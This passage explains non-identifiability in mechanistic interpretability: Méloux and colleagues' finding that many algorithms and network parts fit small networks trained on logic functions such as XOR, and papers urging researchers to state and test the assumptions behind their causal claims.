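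Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that many explanations can fit the same network. They trained very small networks on logic functions so that they could check huge numbers of possible explanations. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 parts of this network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each part had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations. They then used interchange interventions to test two candidate algorithms. Both achieved perfect accuracy, at a total of 159 places in the network.

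The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, with the median number of perfect matches between an algorithm and a network rising from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of matches, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

These networks have only two inputs, so there are few ways to tell algorithms apart. Conversations offer many more, and a developer can choose pairs on which the rival algorithms disagree. That should eliminate many candidates, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly argues that the evidence identifies only a class of explanations that fit it, and that the effect of removing a component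 does not yet show that a function is located only in that component.

How serious this is depends on the explanation's purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough if it helps people predict or control the model's behaviour. A developer who wants to know when a monitor will overlook an unanswered threat may not care whether it uses a flag or compares positions. Claiming that it uses one method rather than the other requires further assumptions, which researchers rarely state. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They want researchers to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. If the claim is that a monitor stores unanswered threats in one component, an obvious assumption to test is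 that no other component also stores them.
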